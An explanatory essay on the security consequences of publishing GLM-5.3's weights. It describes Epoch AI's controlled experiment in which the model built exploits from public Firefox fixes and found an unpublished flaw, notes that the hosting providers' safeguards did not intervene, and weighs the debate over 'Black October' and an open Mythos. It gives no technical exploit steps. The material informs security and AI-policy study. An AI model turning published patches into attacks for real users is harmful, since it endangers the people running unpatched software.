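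*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. They worked on an isolated copy, so no real users were at risk. The model produced a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer, and it succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12.

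Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including experiments and setting up a realistic test environment. A criminal would have to pay for some of that too, and would then have to get people to visit the page. Epoch AI spent about another $100,000 trying the same thing on Chrome and failed.

The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, so GLM-5.3 had done more than read other people's repairs. When Firefox's defences blocked its first approach, it found another that worked. Epoch AI reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in the version released on 27 October. This should make similar attacks harder.

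Epoch AI paid companies to run the model, so it did not need to download it. None of those companies' safeguards intervened, including Z.ai's, which is awkward for Z.ai because it had promised to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. But Z.ai had also said it would allow authorised security testing, and a company that sees only the requests may find it very hard to tell testing from an attack.

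Holding back weights does little about the patch gap. A delay gives people time to repair flaws they already know about before attackers get the model. But programmers publish new fixes all the time, and attackers may exploit the flaw each one reveals before users install it. If Z.ai had waited until the end of September, attackers could still have used the model on October's fixes. Ament and colleagues instead recommend changing how software makers publish, for instance by keeping a fix private until they can send it to users. Firefox and Chrome have moved to weekly updates, but that is too slow if an attacker needs only two days. A delay can still be useful if companies spend it making changes like these.

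### October's disclosures and an open Mythos

By October, people were arguing about whether the release had done any harm. On October 6, a week after Anthropic's report, Lambert wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April, "the world would have been more or less fine". He thought there would have been more security incidents, but that existing trends would have sped up rather than jumped suddenly. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold people had feared, its weights had been public for more than a month, and little seemed to have changed. Blanco likewise found no serious attack that anyone had publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by that date.

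A run of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people started calling "Black October". One of the vulnerabilities was in the programming platform GitLab. The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to such emergencies were under strain. At the end of the month hackers stole a large sum from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

On 30 October Lambert partly withdrew his claim. He still largely stood by it, but he was nervous and pointed out that he is not a security expert. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for what was coming. He now described it as an expensive and forced change in how everyone works with software. He also gave more credit to those in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability without predicting a catastrophe. He still objected to stronger language, such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin's warning in April that Mythos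 in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster".

None of October's events settles the question, because their links to GLM-5.3 vary a great deal.

| Event in 2026 | Link to GLM-5.3's weights |
|---|---|
| An automated attack on Taiwan's government, which the security company Dream described in August | The attackers used open-source AI agents, but Z.ai had not yet published the weights |
| Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox | Researchers used the model, in an experiment |
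| October's critical vulnerabilities | They followed the release, but Lambert traces none of them to the model |
| The theft from Binance | It followed the release, and Lambert notes that cryptocurrency companies have a long history of such thefts |

A disclosure means that somebody found a flaw and reported it, not that an attack took place. We would expect more disclosures if Project Glasswing, Z.ai's partners and everyone else were searching harder. Lambert read the strain on emergency teams this way, as a sign that the system was working. But the flaws are dangerous until people install the patches, so the increase is consistent with an internet that is less safe this autumn and safer next year.

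The absence of a traced attack is weaker evidence than it seems. If an attacker runs GLM-5.3 on a private machine, investigators might find the damage but never learn which model was used. OpenAI's report that it had seen no strong evidence of GPT-2 misuse had the same limitation. Two months is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool.

Lambert's argument has a more serious problem, because his claim was about April and GLM-5.3 came out in August. By then, Anthropic's partners had repaired many of the flaws Mythos had found. If Mythos's weights had been public from the start, attackers could have searched for those flaws before anyone had patched them. A quiet September could mean that an open Mythos would have done little damage, or that the delay prevented the damage. The many open-source flaws that were still unpatched in August somewhat support Lambert's argument, since attackers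 with GLM-5.3 had plenty left to find and nobody has yet shown that they caused a disaster with it.
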